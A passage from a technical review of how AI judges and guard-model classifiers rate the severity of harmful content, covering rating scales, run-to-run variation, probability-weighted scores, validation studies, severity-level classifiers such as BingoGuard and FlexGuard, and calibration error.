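Most of the gap in bias comes from the −3 to 3 scale, on which −3 means "not at all toxic". Changing only the scale moved a judge's toxicity bias by up to 0.93 points, but by no more than 0.29 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral". A harmless sentence rated 0 becomes a 4 instead of a 1 when converted to the 1–7 scale, and one such mistake in every ten sentences would produce a bias of 0.3.

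Most of the gap in per-item error between the 0–100 and 1–7 scales comes from rounding. Suppose people's mean rating for a sentence is 3.4 and the judge's assessment matches it exactly. On the 0–100 scale the judge can answer 40, which converts to 3.4, but on the 1–7 scale it has to answer 3 and is off by 0.4. If the judges' errors follow a bell curve, rounding to whole numbers would by itself raise the toxicity error from 0.55 to 0.60 and the sentiment error from 0.33 to 0.40. The errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.61 and 0.41. So the judges seem to have made about equally good assessments on both scales and lost some detail when they reported them in whole numbers. That loss matters to anyone who needs a score, but the human annotators also answered in whole numbers, and their ratings have fractions only because they were averaged.

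A better prompt improved accuracy more than a finer scale did. The longest prompt reduced the toxicity error from 0.68 to 0.50, while switching from the 1–7 scale to a finer one reduced it by only about 0.06.

No model was best with every prompt and scale. For toxicity, six models came first in at least one of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, and GLM-5.3 came first in four but ninth in two others. A team that compares judges using one prompt and one scale may therefore choose a model that would not come first with another combination. However, each model's tendency to rate too high or too low persisted across combinations.

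Judges with nearly the same accuracy can make different mistakes. In a separate task, models judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Their accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest. But the reported error rates imply that the longest prompt led to fewer wrong approvals (249 rather than 330) and more wrong rejections (226 rather than 76). A user for whom a wrong approval is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection would be better off with the longest prompt, despite its lower accuracy. Judges of harm with similar accuracy could also differ in how many of their errors are misses and how many are false blocks.

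### A wider range or a finer answer

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results, because AI judges agreed best with people on a short scale. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six datasets, and 25 of them were from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Newer models have since replaced the judges, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the people's mean ratings and the judges' mean ratings.

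| Scale | All 150 items | 25 ToxiGen items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.862 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.832 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.834 |

However, raters could use fractions on every scale, and an answer of 3.7 out of 5 is as detailed as 74 out of 100. The study therefore tests the effect of the number range, not the effect of coarser answers, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that whole numbers from 1 to 7 lose some detail.

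The effect of the range may also be due to sampling error. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but with 150 items a 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale and from 0.74 to 0.85 for the 0–10 scale. These intervals overlap, but the items were the same on all three scales, so a test on the individual ratings could be more sensitive. The dip at 0–10 might be statistically significant in such a test, but the gap of 0.013 between 0–5 and 0–100 probably wouldn't be. For ToxiGen the intervals are about 0.71 to 0.94 and 0.65 to 0.92, which is too imprecise to rank the scales.

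The dip at 0–10 may also have more to do with the people than with the judges. The six judges agreed with one another slightly better on that scale than on the other two. The six women in the study agreed about as well on it as on the others (0.932, against 0.933 and 0.920), but agreement among the six men fell to 0.836, from about 0.90 on the other scales. People rated each scale in separate sessions, so a few careless sessions could have caused the drop. On ToxiGen, the judges' scores hardly depended on the range, with an average intraclass correlation of 0.949 across the three scales.

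The choice between a 0–5 and a 0–100 scale therefore seems to matter little for an AI judge that can give fractional ratings. Permission to use fractions and the prompt's description of each level probably matter more.

### Favored numbers

AI judges use few of the 101 possible answers on a 0–100 scale. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges rated 15,406 chatbot responses for quality. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 different numbers, and between 75% and 99.6% of the scores were multiples of five.

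Counting the numbers overstates the detail, since some of them hardly ever occur. A better measure is the effective number of levels:

effective levels = 1 / (chance that two random items get the same score)

If a judge uses five levels equally often, two random items tie 20% of the time, which counts as five effective levels. By this measure, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels and the 1–5 scale had 3.3 to 4.2. The longer scale therefore had two to three times the resolution, although it has about 20 times as many possible ratings.

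The extra levels contained some information. For the two better judges, the rank correlation with reference scores was 0.60 to 0.64 for a yes/no verdict, about 0.68 for five levels and 0.71 to 0.72 for the 0–100 scale. The reference scores came from GPT-4, so these correlations measure agreement between AI judges. When Gondara and colleagues trained models on the responses selected using each format, they could not detect a difference between the formats.

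The numbers a judge favors depend on the model and the task. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a preference for 4, and *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. But in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026), a judge gave the maximum of 5.0 in 79% of its evaluations on a five-point scale. When the range was 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 most often, in 59% of evaluations. That score is 80% of the way up the range, so after conversion to a common scale, many responses would seem worse than they did on the five-point scale. Nobody would choose this range for a harm scale, but the result shows that a judge doesn't simply form an assessment and then convert it to the prompt's scale.

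Favored numbers affect where to put a cut point. Suppose 15% of responses get exactly 80 and none get 79 or 81. Moving the cut point from "80 and above" to "above 80" would change the label of 15% of responses, while moving it anywhere between 76 and 79 might change nothing. A team should look at the distribution of its judge's scores before choosing a round number as the cut point.

### The same question asked again

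A language model usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so an AI judge can rate the same response 3 one time and 4 the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three models each rated the same chatbot conversations in three identical runs. Alpha between the runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. Those models are now old, but *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) still found that rerunning a popular chatbot benchmark unchanged altered the outcome for 21% of prompts.

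The benchmark's total score moved by only about a point because most of the changes canceled out. In a test of safety ratings, *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) likewise found that average scores varied very little over three runs. A developer comparing two models' averages can rely on such a judge more than a platform can when it uses a single rating to suspend an account.

Averages over few items are less stable. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built an audit, described in *When No Benchmark Exists*, in which one model questions a chatbot about eight scenarios and another rates each conversation on a five-level severity scale. Software converts these ratings to a score from 0 to 100. For chatbots with their safety training intact, the score from one audit was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten audits, while the average of nine was 0.9 points away. They conclude that ten audits are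 enough.

The 0.9 figure is too optimistic because the nine audits behind it are also among the ten in the reference average. The gap must shrink towards zero as the two sets overlap more, however noisy the audits are. If single audits vary by as much as the 8.3 figure implies, a new average of ten would typically be about 2.8 points from the long-run value, and the difference between two chatbots would typically be off by about 4 points. The paper's comparisons rest on differences of 5 to 20 points, so the smaller ones are doubtful. Some of this variation comes from the conversations, which differ between audits, rather than from the judge.

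Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge pick its most likely answer every time, which removes most of the variation but doesn't make the answer any better. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports how often a judge repeats its own score separately from how well it agrees with people. Changing the wording of an input but not its meaning is a harder test of consistency. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this with translations and paraphrases, and also compares different judges on identical inputs. It found that verdicts conflicted more on some of its six safety criteria than on others.

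### Averaging over the judge's probabilities

The randomness comes from probabilities that the software can often read directly. Just before a judge writes its rating, the model has a probability for each possible level. Instead of taking one level, a team can take the average of all of them, weighted by these probabilities. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) gives the formula as

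score = Σ p(y) × y

where *y* is a level and p(y) is its probability.

Here are invented probabilities for three responses that a judge rates for harm from 1 to 5:

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely level | Weighted score | Chance of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.18 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3 | 2.57 | 0.10 |
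| Z | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 5 | 3.18 | 0.50 |

Weighting each rating by its probability gives X a score of 0.02 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.18. At a temperature of zero, the judge gives both X and Y a 3 every time, so its ratings look perfectly consistent but don't show the difference between the two. With ordinary sampling, two ratings of X would match only 33% of the time. The weighted score avoids both problems. Averaging many sampled ratings would also work, but ten ratings would estimate X's score only to within about 0.5 either way.

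*TrustJudge* (2025) defends the weighted score because taking the most likely level can give the same answer for different sets of probabilities. The weighted score can do this too. X and Z have the same weighted score, although X is probably a middling case and Z is probably either harmless or very harmful. The weighted score also assumes equal steps between levels. A platform that escalates responses at level 4 or above would do better to add up the probabilities of those levels, which puts Z well ahead of X and needs no assumption about the distances between levels.

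The same idea works for a yes/no verdict. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as guard models do with "unsafe" and "safe". It describes the sampled verdict as a one-bit version of this number.

Weighting a judge's possible answers by their probability changes the case against short scales. Gondara and colleagues point out that it would make yes/no and five-level formats nearly continuous, and that their results on ties apply only when a judge gives its single most likely answer. A team can therefore write clear descriptions of five levels and still get a fine-grained score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites several earlier studies that favor the weighted average over the single answer, though this research is mostly about text quality, not harm.

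Some providers reveal only part of the probabilities. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) had access to only the 20 most likely tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash and had to assign any missing level a probability of 0.00001. The software also has to find the digit that gives the rating, because a judge that reasons before answering may write other digits first, as in "step 2". After reasoning, such a judge may put nearly all the probability on one level, in which case the probabilities add little to the rating itself. The probabilities are also not necessarily calibrated. If a model favors the number 4, for example, that preference inflates p(4) too.

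### Checks that miss the levels

Researchers often validate an AI judge that rates harm on several levels against people who used only two. In *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), one AI model plays a client who tries to draw harmful replies from an AI counselor, and a judge, GPT-4o-mini (2024), rates the severity from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). To validate the judge, two experts read 100 dialogues and marked each one harmful or not. The researchers counted any severity of 2 or more as harmful and found agreement of 78% to 87%, with a kappa of 0.33 to 0.39. They conclude that the severity rubric captures clinically meaningful distinctions.

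The check can't support that conclusion for levels 2 to 5. If the judge had given a 5 to every dialogue that deserved a 2, and a 2 to every dialogue that deserved a 5, all the agreement figures would be the same.

The check is also weak at the one boundary it tests. The published figures imply that the first expert considered only 9 of 91 dialogues harmless, and that the judge rated 5 of those 9 harmful. They also imply that the judge rated 14 of the 23 dialogues that the second expert considered harmless as harmful. Agreement was still high because most of the dialogues were harmful. The main result depends on this boundary, since it counts everything from level 2 up as a successful attack. By that count, attacks succeeded against the eight counselor models 91% to 99.7% of the time.

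Lee and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rate the counselors' replies. The two judges agreed on whether a reply was harmful for about 53% of all 2,955 replies, with agreement ranging from 41% to 62% depending on the counselor. They attribute the disagreement to differences in how the counselors behaved. Those differences could explain why agreement varies between counselors, but not why it is so low, since both judges read the same replies.

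Two AI judges can agree well on a yes/no question but still differ on the level of harm. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B rated 140 responses to dangerous requests. They agreed 95% of the time on whether the model had complied (kappa 0.90), but gave the same harm level only 63% of the time. When their levels differed, it was nearly always by one. These differences matter to a platform whose cut point lies between two of the higher levels, but not to one that acts only on compliance.

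A more useful check is how often a judge underrates severe cases. Gautam and colleagues measured how often smaller judges gave one of the two mildest ratings to cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. The smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, did so in 44% of these cases. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters did so in about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so in 4% when it judged the cases again. The researchers warn that a judge could rank chatbots in the right order and still miss severe cases in this way. Because the reference ratings also come from an AI judge, the check leaves out severe cases that GPT-5 missed.

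Comparing judges with people on the full scale reveals other problems. For *FUSE* (2026), three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 responses for harm and agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.85 for a single expert. An AI judge put the responses in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.63, but its scores were 18 points higher than theirs. The gap was smallest for the most harmful content. If the experts set a cut point at 60, the judge would push many responses over it that they had scored in the 40s and 50s. A team could correct a constant gap by moving the cut point, but this one depends on severity, so the team would need expert scores along the whole scale. (The experts had habits of their own. One was consistently stricter and scored in steps of five.)

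Correlation would not reveal such a gap, so Han and colleagues used it only as a first filter. They tested how well 54 AI judges rated the accuracy of answers. Of these, 36 correlated with people at 0.80 or more, but 9 of the 36 failed the second test, which compared the judges' kappa with people to the kappa between people.

A single agreement figure can also hide differences between kinds of harm. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) had three AI judges rate the severity of six kinds of risk in medical answers. Alpha was 0.71 for the way an answer expressed doses and 0.66 for its advice on urgency, but only 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-risk medication. The paper attributes this to the first two having recognizable wording, while the last two take clinical judgment. If that is right, AI judges are least consistent on the kinds of risk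 that a platform would most want an expert to rate.

### Ranking responses by harm

People often agree better on which of two responses is worse than on how bad each one is, so it makes sense to have AI judges compare responses too. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) collected replies from three small models to 984 prompts that tended to provoke harmful output. Pairs of students marked each reply as harmless or ranked it from 1 to 3 by harmfulness. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, all since superseded, did the same.

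The study measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many items two rankings share at each depth. The judges agreed more with each other (0.70 to 0.79) than with the students (0.53 to 0.60). On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, the students agreed more with the experts (0.66) than the judges did (0.44 to 0.57). The judges were also more lenient than the students. Students found 61% of one small model's replies harmful, and the judge closest to them found 56%.

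Newer models may well do better, but the order of the options can influence a judge's choice in a comparison, and better knowledge of harm wouldn't fix that. Gondara and colleagues had judges compare every pair of responses to a prompt, always in the order they were listed. When there were four responses, the last in the list won 45% of the time with one judge, and the first won 67% of the time with another. Each position should have won about 25% of the time, because position had nothing to do with quality. Running every comparison in both orders cancels this preference on average, but it doubles the number of comparisons.

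### Panels of judges

Models differ in the direction of their bias, so averaging the ratings of several should reduce it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff formed every possible panel of three judges that used different models and could also differ in their prompts and scales. The average toxicity bias of these panels was 35% lower than that of a single judge, fairly close to the 42% reduction expected if the judges' biases were independent and equally likely to go either way. When all three judges used the same prompt and scale, the reduction was only 19%, presumably because a flaw in the prompt or scale biases every model in the same direction. Most of the benefit came from adding the second judge, and judges beyond the third added little.

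A panel of AI judges isn't necessarily more accurate than its best member. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74. Voting triples the cost and gains nothing if a team already knows which judge is best, but otherwise it avoids the risk of picking the one at 0.56. The changing ranks in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study also suggest that the best judge under one prompt may not be the best under another.

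Neither averaging nor voting can remove an error that all the judges share. In the study by Atil and colleagues, the three judges' ratings were closer to one another than to people's ratings, and all three judges found less harm than the students did. A panel of the three would have been lenient too, and their close agreement would have made the result look reliable. Only human ratings can expose a shared error. A random sample of a platform's traffic would contain too few severe responses to reveal it, so the team needs to select enough responses for people to rate at every level the judge uses, including some that the judge called harmless.

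## Safety classifiers that output levels and those that output scores

Platforms that check every message usually need something cheaper and faster than an AI judge, and many use a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe". Software can turn this answer into a score by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. Some developers have instead trained classifiers to output severity levels, and one team has trained one to output a severity score from 0 to 100.

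### How two words become a probability

A guard model gives a logit to every token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next. Its harm probability depends only on the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe", d = z_unsafe − z_safe:

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

The probability that a guard model assigns to "unsafe" need not track severity, because most guard models learn only from safe/unsafe labels. The training penalty for each example is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If a crude insult and a bomb-making guide are both labeled "unsafe", training pushes both probabilities toward 1, and nothing in the penalty favors a higher probability for the guide. The model gives intermediate probabilities mainly when it can't predict which label annotators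 would choose. An obvious insult may therefore score 0.99 while a veiled hint about nerve agents scores 0.6.

In practice the two are related, because mild content is often borderline content as well. Yin and colleagues measured how often guards flag harmful responses at each of their four severity levels:

| Guard model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 46% | 77% | 75% |
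| WildGuard | 7% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| MD-Judge | 17% | 62% | 90% | 90% |
| BingoGuard | 19% | 75% | 95% | 97% |

Detection rises steeply up to level 3, so the probabilities must contain some information about severity. Above level 3, detection hardly changes, and two of the guards flag slightly fewer of the worst responses.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the probability of "unsafe" is only weakly related to severity. They report that the average probability was above 0.9 at every severity level for both Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard. These averages must leave out the responses that the guards missed, because Llama Guard 3 flagged only 10% of the level 1 responses, and its average over all of them couldn't be higher than about 0.55. The finding therefore applies to flagged responses, whose probabilities are mostly close to 1.

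They also looked at 279 questions that had several responses of different severity. Llama Guard 3's probabilities put the responses in the wrong order for 56 questions, MD-Judge's for 70 and BingoGuard's for 80. Each classifier got the order right for at least 71% of the questions, which is better than "weakly related" suggests. But a probability that is close to 1 for both detailed instructions and directly actionable ones would be little help to a platform that wants to treat them differently.

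### Classifiers that output levels

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) defines three severity levels by what it takes to deal with the harm. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and needs professionals or the government to step in. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, and dealing with it takes national or international resources. The dataset has 265,000 question-answer pairs. Of the harmful pairs, 13.5% are minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe, so the scale has only about 1.8 effective levels.

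They trained a classifier on these labels and report 85% accuracy for severity. It gave the right level to 47% of the minor cases, 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones. Those rates could average 85% only if every case were moderate, so the reported accuracy must also count safe answers. With the dataset's proportions of minor, moderate and severe cases, the classifier would give the right level to about 77% of harmful answers, compared with 72.5% for a classifier that always chose "moderate".

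For BingoGuard, Yin and colleagues needed responses at every severity level but had trouble getting them from ordinary models, which tend to refuse. They fine-tuned a separate model to write responses at each level, then labeled each new response with the level of the model that wrote it. Only 2,600 of the 54,897 training examples have severity labels, and people didn't check those individually, though they did check the labels of all 988 test examples. On a sample of 200, the annotators' ordinal alpha was 0.67, the customary minimum.

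The usual measure of such classifiers is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

BingoGuard's F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 73 at level 1, 79 at level 2, 82 at level 3 and 81 at level 4. GPT-4o, a 2024 model given five examples in its prompt, averaged 54. The test favors BingoGuard because the models that generated BingoGuard's training data were trained on responses from the same pool as the test set.

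In the BingoGuard paper's own experiment, including severity levels in training made little difference to the detection of harmful content, although the abstract says it improves detection significantly. BingoGuard detected 79.2% of the harmful test responses with the severity task and 78.9% without it, and its average F1 on public benchmarks was slightly lower with the task (84.1 against 84.5). Replacing easy training responses with harder ones that an early version had missed raised detection by 3.3 points.

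Adding safe/unsafe labels to severity training did help. A model trained only to predict severity had an average F1 of 69.3, and training it on safe/unsafe labels as well raised this to 78.4. A developer who only wants to block or allow responses therefore has little reason to collect severity labels, but one who wants levels should also train on safe/unsafe data.

BingoGuard's low detection rate at level 1 was partly deliberate. Yin and colleagues left level 1 responses out of the safe/unsafe training because including them lowered F1 on other benchmarks, probably because those benchmarks treat such responses as safe.

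Alibaba's Qwen3Guard handles this kind of disagreement by adding a "controversial" class between safe and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). In tests by Ding and colleagues, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 from 64 to 81 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, but lowered it from 86 to 82 on the prompts in Aegis 2.0. The technical report's averages use whichever mode did better on each benchmark. That is reasonable for a platform that knows its own policy, but it gives Qwen3Guard an advantage in comparisons with models that have only one mode.

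### A benchmark with three degrees of strictness

Ding and colleagues built FlexBench to test whether one classifier can serve platforms with different policies. It has 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Half are benign, and the rest are divided equally among low, moderate, high and extreme severity. A strict platform counts everything above benign as unsafe, a moderate one allows low severity, and a loose one allows low and moderate severity.

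Their own classifier, FlexGuard, writes out its reasoning and then a score from 0 to 100. Public datasets mostly have only safe/unsafe labels, so an AI judge supplied the training scores. The judge followed a rubric that starts from a base value for the severity level and adds points for aggravating features. In one example, a response describing methods of torture gets 80 for detailed violence, 8 for how concentrated the violent content is, 3 for describing several methods and 3 because violence takes up most of the text, for a total of 94.

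The researchers then adjusted each score to fit the original dataset's label. They compressed the scores of safe items into the range from 0 to 40 and those of unsafe items into the range from 40 to 100. An unsafe item that the judge scored 30, in the middle of the "low" band, moves to 40 + 0.3 × 60 = 58, near the top of the "moderate" band. A safe item with the same score moves to 12, which is "benign". The adjustment raised agreement with human labels by about two points, but it moved many items out of the level the rubric gave them.

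FlexGuard learned from these scores in two stages. It first learned to imitate the judge's reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Users can apply the default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 or tune their own on labeled examples. The table gives the mean and lowest F1 across the three degrees of strictness.

| Model | What it outputs | Prompts: mean | Prompts: worst | Responses: mean | Responses: worst |
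|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | Score from 0 to 100 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 75.8 |
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | Score from 0 to 100 | 80.3 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 75.8 |
| Doubao-1.8 | Safe/unsafe, with a rubric for each policy | 77.3 | 73.8 | 76.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 | Safe/unsafe, with a rubric for each policy | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3Guard | Probability | 75.1 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 69.2 |
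| BingoGuard | Levels | 74.2 | 68.3 | 76.6 | 74.8 |
| Classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF | Levels | – | – | 76.9 | 74.2 |

FlexGuard has the best results in every column of the paper's table, but its lead is much smaller on responses. The text reports a 9.64% gain over GPT-5 on responses, while the figures in the table imply 3.7%.

### Whether the score or the training made the difference

FlexBench's results can't show whether scores work better than levels, because the threshold in all three policies is at the edge of a severity level. A classifier that always chose the correct one of the five levels would get a perfect F1 under every policy, and a classifier that output scores from 0 to 100 could do no better. To show whether distinguishing severity within a level helps, the benchmark would need a platform whose threshold fell inside a level.

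The comparison on prompts is also unfair because BingoGuard was trained to assign severity levels only to responses. Its plain safe/unsafe answers did better on prompts than its levels did (75.7 against 74.2). On responses, its worst result is only one point below FlexGuard's.

Some of the probability-based results are low because the thresholds were poorly tuned. Under the moderate policy, 37.5% of FlexBench items are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged every item would have an F1 of 54.55. WildGuard got the same score on responses after Ding and colleagues tuned its threshold, although its untuned answers had scored 77.5. Qwen3Guard's loose mode, without tuning, averaged 77.8 on responses, better than its tuned probability. On prompts, using strict mode for the strict and moderate policies and loose mode for the loose policy would give 73.6, only 1.5 points below the tuned probability.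 Three well-placed levels can therefore perform about as well as a fine-grained probability.

The most useful evidence comes from versions of FlexGuard with parts of the training removed:

| What the model learned from | Prompts: mean F1 | Responses: mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores, low for safe items and high for unsafe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
| The judge's severity scores, adjusted to the labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
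| The same scores, plus reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 80.3 |

(The table omits a version trained on unadjusted scores, because the paper gives it a mean of 67.0 on prompts and a worst case of 73.1, which is impossible.)

Making the output continuous did not improve results on prompts and worsened them on responses. Results improved once the training data described severity, and reinforcement learning added a few more points. The gain may look larger than it is because the safe/unsafe version is a weak baseline. WildGuard's plain answers averaged 71.3 on prompts, and the improvement from severity scores is about half as large when measured against that figure.

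FlexGuard also had an advantage because it learned from the kind of rubric that defined the benchmark. For FlexBench, a language model used the researchers' rubrics to draft a category and severity for each item, and people checked and corrected the drafts. The other guards were never given those rubrics. Annotators who start from a draft may also leave a doubtful severity level unchanged, which would bring the benchmark's labels closer to those such a model would assign using the rubric.

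The judge that labeled FlexGuard's training data matched people's severity levels for 70% of prompts and 63% of responses before the adjustment. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the human levels, so it usually got the order right even when it missed the level. That is a reason to keep its scores instead of reducing them to levels early. A direct test, which Ding and colleagues didn't run, would train the same model on the same judgments, once as scores and once as five levels, and compare the two versions at thresholds that fall within a level.

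### Expected calibration error

FlexGuard's creators call its score "calibrated", but they mean that it fits the severity rubric and the original labels, not that 60% of items with a score of 60 are harmful. For probabilities, the usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort items into bins by score, take the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of harmful items, and average the gaps:

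ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share harmful in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin *b* and *N* is the total. (Papers on guard models often use the model's confidence in its chosen label and the accuracy of that label instead.)

Suppose a classifier gives only four scores to 400 responses:

| Score | Responses | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
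| 0.4 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

With ten bins, each score has its own bin and the ECE is 0.10. With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin has an average score of 0.25, and 25% of its responses are harmful. The upper bin has an average score of 0.75, and 75% of its responses are harmful. The ECE is then 0, although no score is right. A user who trusted that result and set a decision threshold of 0.15 would allow the first 100 responses, 20% of which are harmful.

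Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can understate calibration error but not overstate it, if there is enough data to measure each bin exactly. It can understate the error because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. For any fixed set of bins, they can construct a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a real image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

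Small samples bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten responses a score of 0.5, the share that turn out to be harmful will differ from 0.5 by 12 percentage points on average, by chance. Using many bins with few responses in each can therefore make the ECE too high, although using a few wide bins can make it too low.

The ECE is also a poor measure of calibration for rare harms, because it weights each bin by the number of responses in it. Suppose a guard correctly scores 9,900 of 10,000 responses near 0 and scores the other 100 at 0.9, but only 50 of those 100 are harmful. The ECE is about 0.004, which looks excellent, although half of the flagged responses are false alarms.

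### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of calibration in guard models, covering nine models and 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). The models were generally overconfident, and several gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. Even an accurate model could be poorly calibrated, as WildGuard was on prompts designed to get around safety training, where it had an F1 of 92.8 and an ECE of 34.9%.

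Newer models haven't solved the problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guards on seven datasets, including their own LLaDA-Guard. That model doesn't predict a verdict directly. It hides parts of a text and compares how well it can fill them in when told that the text is safe and when told that it is unsafe. Here are six of the 13:

| Guard model | Average ECE | Lowest on any dataset | Highest on any dataset |
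|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% | 65.4% |

Calibration differences between datasets are larger than most of those between guards, so a platform can learn little about calibration on its own traffic from a vendor's average. Some of the variation must arise because the datasets define harm differently, and one probability can't match two different policies. For example, Qwen3Guard's highest error is on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, but Ding and colleagues found that loose mode fits that dataset much better.

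Calibration figures from different papers aren't comparable either. On OpenAI's dataset, Liu and colleagues report 33.8% for WildGuard and 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues report 20.6% and 7.1%. The papers may have used different bins, prompt templates or versions of the data.

Classifiers with similar ECEs can also make very different mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and another guard, NemoGuard, have almost the same average ECE (12.7% and 12.6%), but Llama Guard 4's average logarithmic penalty is more than three times as high (1.69 against 0.50). That penalty weighs confident mistakes most heavily, so some of Llama Guard 4's wrong scores must be extremely close to 0 or 1. These are the worst mistakes for a cautious platform, because a harmful response with a score of 0.0001 gets past almost any threshold.

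A guard's probability can depend on text it wasn't asked to judge. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, then asked guards to judge only the response. The unsafe prompt raised the rate at which the response was flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The rate hardly changed for NemoGuard, which has a separate template for judging responses.

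### Correcting the scores

The simplest correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant *T* before turning them into probabilities. The formula is the same as for an AI judge's sampling temperature, but here it only changes the reported score. With *T* = 2.7, a harm probability of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and with *T* = 9 it becomes 0.62.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) found that six general models, all now old, needed temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0. Temperature scaling cut their ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original value. It worked much less well for Liu and colleagues, leaving Llama Guard 3's average ECE for prompts at 16.1% and raising MD-Judge's for responses from 11.4% to 14.5%. They fitted each temperature on one dataset and applied it to others, while Hu used one half of a pool for fitting and the other half for testing. A platform will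 therefore probably need labeled examples from its own traffic.

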